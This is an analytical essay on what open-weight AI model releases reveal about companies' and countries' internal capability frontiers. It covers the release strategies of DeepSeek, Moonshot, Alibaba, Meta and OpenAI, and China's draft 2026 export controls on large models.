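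Recruitment gives DeepSeek a reason to publish its methods as well as its models. Liang told investors that keeping his team together was the one thing he could not compromise on, and that openness gives employees a sense of achievement. Researchers can win recognition for a clever new design even when the model that uses it is small or well behind the leading models. A company that publishes mainly to attract researchers may therefore reveal its best ideas before it reports its best benchmark scores.

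### Moonshot's change of mind

In an interview with Tencent News in early 2024, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued that it would probably make no sense for a company with a leading model to publish it, and that companies that were behind were more likely to publish theirs. Moonshot's own models were closed at the time.

In a personal blog post, Moonshot engineer Justin Wong gave three reasons for releasing the weights of Kimi K2, which the company had published by July 2025. First, he thought a closed K2 would have received only a small fraction of the attention. Second, he expected outside programmers to improve the software around the model, and some had adapted it to other hardware within a day. Third, he argued that openness forces a company to build a better model, because other people have to be able to get good results from the released files alone. A hosted product can combine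 a mediocre model with hidden prompts and extra software.

Wong was writing in a personal capacity, so his post is weaker evidence of Moonshot's policy than a company statement would be. Still, Moonshot's quick release of both its 2026 flagship models fits his emphasis on reputation. A company that wanted fame would lose much of the benefit if it published a clearly weaker model.

Moonshot also protects its revenue, but by other means. It was the only seller of K3 for the first 11 days. Axios put K3's price at roughly $12 per million tokens, close to Anthropic's mid-tier models and well above what Moonshot had charged for earlier releases. The licence requires large resellers to make a separate agreement with the company. These measures reduce the revenue Moonshot loses by publishing a strong model, so its interest in sales doesn't by itself imply a large gap between its internal and released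 models.

Yang's 2024 argument may still explain when Moonshot would stop releasing weights. K3 and K3.1 Pro were the strongest open-weight models of their time but trailed the best closed ones, so Moonshot released weights while it was behind, as Yang had predicted a company would. It would have more to lose if it ever took the overall lead, but nobody has yet been able to test whether it would then stop. The same could happen with any open developer, which would bias the public record. Open-weight models would seem unable to take the lead because the companies that took it had stopped releasing weights.

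### Alibaba keeps its largest models

Graham Webster of Stanford, the author of Transpacifica, writes that Alibaba kept its best model proprietary for the first time shortly before April 2026. The change seems to have been more gradual, since Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025.

Observers wondered whether the Chinese government was behind the decision. Webster thinks it was company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their strongest models in the following months. That is a good argument against a general order to stop publishing, but a private request to Alibaba alone would have produced the same pattern.

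Alibaba plausibly withholds its largest Qwen models for commercial reasons. It runs a large cloud business and can earn money from open models when customers rent its computers to run them, but customers can also run those models on a competitor's cloud. Publishing only the smaller models attracts developers to the Qwen family and leaves Alibaba the only seller of its best product. Alibaba also probably has more computing power than Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it can serve more of the demand itself and would lose more sales by publishing its largest models.

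In July 2026 Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model that it described as second only to Fable, according to Hindustan Times. If that was roughly right, someone who looked only at Alibaba's downloadable models could have missed a system near the public frontier. But this is Alibaba's own claim, and outsiders can check less with a preview than with published weights.

Alibaba's policy may not be fixed. ChinaTalk's October list of Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters includes both Qwen 3.8 Max and a model called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Alibaba usually puts the total and active parameter counts in the names of its open-weight models, so it may have decided to publish one of its largest models as well, though the name alone doesn't confirm this.

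### Meta's retreat from open release

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest commercial case for open weights in July 2024, in the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta published with Llama 3.1. He wanted Llama to become an industry standard, as the operating system Linux had, so that Meta would never depend on a rival's closed platform. He complained about the limits Apple had placed on Meta's phone apps. He also argued that Meta would lose little by publishing its models, because selling access to them was not its business and because competition was so close that no single release would give away a large advantage.

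These arguments imply a small gap between a company's released and internal models. A company that doesn't sell access to its models has little to lose by publishing its best one, and a model has to be good to become a standard. But in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that April, Zuckerberg had said he was not committed to publishing everything and would stop if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

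By July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was giving more reasons for caution. In a letter on "personal superintelligence" he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, and that publishing them might mainly help competitors. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, released the small Muse Glimmer in August, and published Muse Spark Open in October.

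Large size has proved a weak reason to withhold a model. Meta published Muse Spark Open although it is twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and Moonshot had already found many users for a model more than three times as large.

The timing fits a concern about competitors better than a need for extra safety training. Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after launching the stronger Muse Wonder models, when Spark was no longer its best product and Meta had less to lose by giving it away. Extra safety training could explain part of the 71-day wait. It doesn't explain why the wait ended just after the replacement arrived, although that could be a coincidence.

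Meta's 2024 arguments were probably sincere as well as convenient. When it published Llama 3.1 405B, it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and an open release was an effective way to win users. Its position changed once it had a closed model close to the leaders and much higher costs to recover. An analyst who used the 2024 letter to interpret Meta's 2026 releases would expect them to be near the company's best, and would be wrong by at least 17 points, the gap between its open and closed models in October.

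If Meta continues in this way, each large open release will mostly show what the company could do one product generation earlier, so it will be more useful for dating Meta's past progress than for estimating its current limit.

### OpenAI, competition and misuse

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's size, design and training. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority.

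When OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, it presented the models as a complement to its hosted ones. It said the new models were for developers who wanted to run a model on their own machines, and for smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not easily use a closed service. Altman also told CNBC that Chinese competition had influenced the decision. He said that without an American alternative, the world would mostly build on Chinese open models.

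OpenAI could pursue both aims without publishing its best system. Reaching people with ordinary computers required a model small enough to run on them, and competing with DeepSeek and Alibaba required only matching their open models. The capability of gpt-oss is therefore some evidence of how strong Chinese open models were in mid-2025, but little evidence of OpenAI's limits. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later, which is consistent with a company protecting its main product.

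OpenAI also acted on its safety concerns. Altman postponed the release in July 2025 for further tests, and pointed out that nobody can recall weights after publication. OpenAI filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, and funded the worst-case retraining study before release. The delay and expense suggest that the concern was real.

Fear of misuse affects the evidence differently from fear of lost sales, because a developer worried about one kind of harm can remove that ability and publish the rest, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking. Outsiders should then discount the model's scores in that subject and take its other scores more or less at face value. A poor biology score from gpt-oss, for example, would be almost no evidence that OpenAI's private models are weak in biology.

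When a company withholds a whole model, its two motives are hard to separate, because both are reasons to keep the strongest system private. Comparing scores across subjects can help. If misuse were the only concern and the developer could remove dangerous abilities cleanly, its open-weight model would trail its closed one in hacking and biology and nearly match it elsewhere. That explanation doesn't fit Meta's 17-point gap, which is on an index made up largely of office work, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI's gap of at least 12.5 points in fixing software bugs is harder to interpret. Better programming also makes a model better at hacking, so a developer might withhold its best programming model solely because it feared misuse.

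## What releases show about a country's frontier

If *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are the internal frontiers of a country's companies and government agencies, its national frontier is the highest of them:

*N* = max(*F*₁, *F*₂, …)

Let *O* be the score of the country's best open-weight model, and let *F*ⱼ be the internal frontier of the company that published it. Then

*N* − *O* = (*N* − *F*ⱼ) + (*F*ⱼ − *O*)

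The first bracket is how far the country's strongest developer is ahead of the company that published the best open-weight model. The second is that company's internal gap. Neither can be negative, so the model sets a minimum for the country's capability as well as the company's, but the country's true level may be much further above that minimum. In the earlier invented example, country A's best open-weight model scored 60. Its publisher, Northlake, had a system at 75, and the closed company Orrin had one at 83. The first bracket was therefore 8 points and the second 15, for a total shortfall of 23.

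Knowing more about the publisher helps only with the second bracket. Even if DeepSeek publishes the model it runs, that is no evidence of what its closed competitors have.

Once Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, any country with enough chips could run it, but the release is evidence only of China's ability to build a model that strong. The difference between having a model and being able to build one can distort rankings by nationality. If Cursor, an American company, had published the weights of Composer 2, a simple ranking would have credited the United States with a model whose base came from Moonshot.

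### ByteDance and Alibaba

In China, the size of the first bracket depends mainly on large companies that keep their best models closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the hardest to judge. *ByteDance разработает ИИ-модель с 10 трлн параметров* (Воробьева, 2026) cites an August Financial Times report that ByteDance was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. Reuters could not confirm the report, and ByteDance did not comment.

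The model was then in its first stage of training, which the Financial Times said usually takes three to six months. On that schedule, ByteDance would finish the stage by early February 2027 and might have finished it by the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. Nobody could have learned this from any downloadable Chinese model. A larger model isn't necessarily better, and the run could have failed. But the argument that a company short of chips cannot hide a second large base model is much weaker for ByteDance, which has far more money than Moonshot.

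Alibaba is easier to follow because it announces more. In September it said it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Anyone who can use Alibaba's service can still test such a model, so it is part of China's public frontier even though it isn't in the open-weight record.

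CAISI's comparison of the United States and China covers only publicly released models, so it leaves out ByteDance's unfinished model and the systems that American companies keep private. Its eight-month figure is for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. An analyst who applies that figure to China as a whole is assuming that no other Chinese company had anything better.

### How far American open models understate the United States

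The United States is a useful test of estimating a country's frontier from its open-weight models, because its best closed models are on sale and testers can measure how wrong the estimate would have been. In Raschka's ranking of 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, matched the level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, on 9 June. A rival who saw only American open weights would have judged the country's frontier to be about six months behind where it was.

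The date was favourable to the method because Amazon had published Ergo only two days before. On 30 November, the best American open-weight model scored lower than Ergo, and the first closed model to reach that lower score must have come out no later than Fable 5. The error that day was therefore at least 174 days, and probably much more.

When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26 points higher than the best downloadable model from any country. An estimate of the American public frontier based on American open-weight models would therefore have been at least 26 points too low.

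These figures exclude unreleased systems. If the leading American companies had internal models one to three months ahead of their products, the error on 3 December would rise from six months to between seven and nine. The range is an assumption, but OpenAI took 117 days to release o3 after announcing it, so three months is realistic.

Most of the error in the American case comes from the first bracket. Amazon published Ergo, but Anthropic built the Claude models, so a rival could not have learned how good Fable 5.2 was even from a complete inventory of Amazon's unreleased models.

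### Does the same correction suit China?

An analyst might be tempted to add the American six months to China's best open-weight model. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier. Moving China forward by 177 days gives

93 − 177 = −84

which would put China's best public model 84 days ahead of every other public model in the world. That can't be right, because Raschka ranked an American model, Claude Fable 5.2, first among all those the public could use. For Chinese models on public sale, the correction can be at most 93 days, and it is zero if no closed Chinese product was better than K3.1 Pro.

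Chinese open-weight models are a much better guide to China's public frontier than American ones are to America's. The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all publish the weights of models close to the best they sell. In the United States, Anthropic sells the top model and publishes no weights, and OpenAI's only recent open-weight models were well below its flagship.

The 93-day limit applies only to released systems. By the earlier estimate, Moonshot's internal models may have been one to three months ahead of K3.1 Pro. ByteDance's or Alibaba's could have been further ahead, and a secret state programme could be ahead of any company in either country.

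A sensible estimate for China would start with tests of Alibaba's and ByteDance's hosted models, which would provide direct evidence in place of the borrowed American figure, and then add an allowance for unreleased work. The allowance would be mostly guesswork, but on these figures public models alone could not produce a six-month error for China, as they do for the United States. If Moonshot and its open competitors stopped publishing their flagship models, China would resemble the United States more closely and the American correction would fit it better.

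### China's draft export controls

Governments can change what developers publish. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies subject to export bans or restrictions. In published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry said it had taken advice from major companies beforehand, which fits reports of the summer talks.

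Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The prohibited group includes models trained on China's most sensitive "core data" and advanced tools for generating malicious code. The most important entry for open-weight releases is in the licensed group and covers the core technology of large models, meaning the weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture, along with methods for training and running the model efficiently.

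A model would fall under that entry if it met any one of three tests. One is training that took at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. With its 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would need training on about 160 trillion tokens to get there:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion.

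Another test is whether a model has at least 2 trillion parameters in total. K3 and K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion each, both do. Chinese models often have very many parameters but use few of them per token, so they reach this limit long before the limit on training compute. If ByteDance's reported model had 10 trillion parameters, used the same share of them per token as K3 and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, training it would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than half the training limit, though the model would be five times the size limit.

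The remaining test is a "global leading" level of capability, which the draft defines as ranking in the world's top ten. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) states that the test uses the model's ranking at the time of export. Possible measures include overall performance, specialised ability, safety, training efficiency and how much customers use the model, but the draft does not name the organisation whose ranking would apply. A model well below 2 trillion parameters could therefore need a licence because it is in the top ten on a single list.

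Reports disagree about whether the controls apply only to models trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines this broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Bloomberg article in The Straits Times says the controls cover models that were trained on such data and also meet the size or ranking test. On that reading, a company could avoid the controls by keeping important data out of its training, and outsiders would have no way to check. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate ground for control, with its own exceptions. One exception covers models whose training used no more than 0.1% important data, if they also meet certain safety conditions. The firm says these exceptions do not exempt a model from the three capability tests.

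The law firm's reading is more likely to be right. ChinaTalk also says that meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the data condition and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control. If that reading is right, K3.1 Pro is covered because of its size alone, whatever Moonshot trained it on.

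### Why publishing gets easier treatment

The proposed treatment of a restricted model depends on how the company shares it. The table follows the ministry's answers and the law firms' analyses.

| How a company shares a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Compact version that runs on a customer's device | Outside the controls |
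| Running the model on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, automatic approval possible |
| Giving the weights to a foreign customer | Licence needed |
| Publishing the weights as open source | Licence needed, automatic approval possible |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

A company would not need permission to export weights that anyone can already download. Uploading new weights would still seem to count as an export, since otherwise the ministry would have no reason to offer automatic licences for it. The ministry says these licences would allow export almost as soon as a company files the paperwork. But Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post it was still unclear what the process would mean in practice.

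Under the draft, a company could find it easier to release its weights publicly than to give them to one foreign customer. That makes sense if the ministry wants Chinese models to spread widely while keeping control over private deals. But a hosted service needs no licence, so the draft would make it slightly simpler for a company that has not decided whether to publish its weights to offer a hosted service instead.

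The list of core technology also covers more than the weights. Outsiders learned how Moonshot controlled K3's training from the company's technical report, and a cautious legal department might cut such details from future reports even if the company still released the weights.

### Did Moonshot register K3.1 Pro?

The licensing rules are only proposals, but one part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register with the ministry before exporting them. This applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in other cases that the ministry may specify. Exporters must decide for themselves whether a planned export qualifies. When they register, they tell the ministry about the recipient, the technology and its use, but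 do not ask for approval.

K3.1 Pro was an early test. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 23 October, a week after the rule took effect, and promised the weights for 4 November, as Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports. Moonshot released the weights on that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face.

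The release probably needed registering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", so the company could hardly claim it was below the 2-trillion-parameter limit. Moonshot also published the weights under a licence that lets people abroad use them, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing weights as an example of an export that requires registration. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases.

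However, Akin considers it unsettled which activities need registration. The announcement's examples are transfers and licences of intellectual property, which usually have a named recipient, whereas an upload to a public website has none. Whether Moonshot registered the release does not appear to be public. If it did, registration caused no visible delay, since K3.1 Pro's weights came out 12 days after the service, compared with 11 days for K3, before the rule existed.

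Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the export ban as a proposal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, also treats the measures as a draft, although the firm seems to have written it before comments closed. No final list appears to have come out by then, so the registration rule remained in force.

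On 26 November, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported a related plan by the commerce ministry and seven other departments to promote large-model services abroad. It encourages AI companies to expand overseas on condition that they prevent technology from leaking out. Hosted services meet that condition more easily than published weights do.

### American policy

The figure of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in American policy in a 2023 executive order. The Biden administration used it again in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights. The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had published, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses the same figure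 to decide which developers must disclose safety information.

American developers do not appear to need a general federal licence to publish weights. Amazon's and Meta's open-weight models trail the best American products because of company decisions, and the six-month correction could shrink quickly if a leading company published a flagship model.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, which had been released three days earlier, according to Shivam. The restrictions made the model unavailable for about three weeks. Anthropic lost no capability in that time, but an analyst who tested only publicly available American services would have rated the United States lower than on 11 June.

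The episode matters for the calibration because a rival can measure the American error only while American companies sell their best models. If Washington regularly limited access to new closed models, foreign analysts would have to rely more on reports and older products to judge the United States, as they now do with ByteDance.

### What a legal ceiling would do

The draft's automatic licences currently allow strong open releases. If China later refused licences for models above some level of capability, its releases would become much weaker evidence of its frontier.

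Suppose three companies in a country would publish models scoring 55, 62 and 70, but the government bans the publication of any model scoring above 60. A year later, the companies would publish models scoring 68, 75 and 84 if they could, but the best open-weight model still scores at most 60. A foreign analyst who looks only at releases sees no progress, although the best model the companies would have published has improved by 14 points.

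Without such a law, having several competing developers makes this mistake less likely. If one company holds back its best model, another may publish one nearly as strong, and the national minimum falls only a little. A law affects every company at once, so having several developers no longer helps.

Several Chinese developers may have begun limiting the hacking ability of the models they release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced this ability in its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that recent models from Alibaba and Moonshot also have weaker offensive skills. They connect these decisions with signals from the Chinese government, including a proposed export ban on tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Whatever each company's reason, an analyst who uses open weights to estimate China's hacking ability should now allow for several developers limiting it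 in their releases. DeepSeek's models reduce this problem as long as DeepSeek doesn't do the same, because China's ability is at least that of its strongest open model.

If the three tests in the draft became real limits, the effect of the 2-trillion-parameter limit would be the easiest to spot, because anyone can count the parameters in a model file. ChinaTalk expects the next models from several Chinese developers to exceed 2 trillion parameters, but notes that companies could design models to stay under the limit. If several new models had 1.9 trillion parameters, the law would be a better explanation than a shared technical preference.

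A limit based on the top ten would be harder to notice, because it would rise as other companies released better models. A company could wait until its model fell to eleventh place on every list that counted, then publish it. If that took five months, its open-weight models would improve at the normal pace but always arrive five months late. The trend would not reveal the delay, just as it would not reveal that a company always held back the same number of points.

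Companies might also make separate domestic and overseas versions of a model. Moonshot already has two versions of K3.1 Pro, with and without hacking data in the later training, so this would take little extra technical work. Testers abroad who downloaded the overseas version would underestimate the company's capability even if they measured that version correctly. The company could not release the weights of the stronger domestic version even inside China, because someone would soon copy the files abroad. It would have to keep that version on its own servers or give it only to trusted customers. Foreign testers who could use the Chinese service might detect the difference by giving both versions the same tasks, but they could not test a version available only to government customers.

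### Will Beijing keep the releases flowing?

China seems unlikely to impose such a ceiling soon. The commerce ministry lists encouraging open source among its aims for the AI controls, and has promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. Global Times is state-run, so the article is better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what officials will do. China also has a practical reason to keep allowing releases, because open weights have won Chinese companies users and influence abroad that they would struggle to win with hosted services alone.

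The release of K3.1 Pro supports this view. The model was more than large enough to fall under the draft licensing rules, yet Moonshot announced a release date after the draft came out and released the weights on time. One release during a consultation period is limited evidence, though. The rules were not yet in force, and officials had little reason to start a public dispute over a model already on sale.

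The draft could even lead to more releases for a while. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules are final, because weights that are already public would be exempt. A company might therefore publish a model sooner after finishing it than it normally would, which would make the release unusually good evidence of the company's current ability. A pause in the following months could then reflect the earlier rush more than slower progress.

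The opposing argument is that a licensing system is easy to tighten once it exists. Officials could make automatic licences conditional or slow without a new law, and the vague top-ten test would let them apply the system to almost any strong model. They would have the most reason to do so if a Chinese model took the overall lead or became clearly better at hacking than its competitors. China is therefore likely to keep allowing releases while its open models are behind the best American ones, but those releases would be a poor guide to what it would allow if its models moved ahead.
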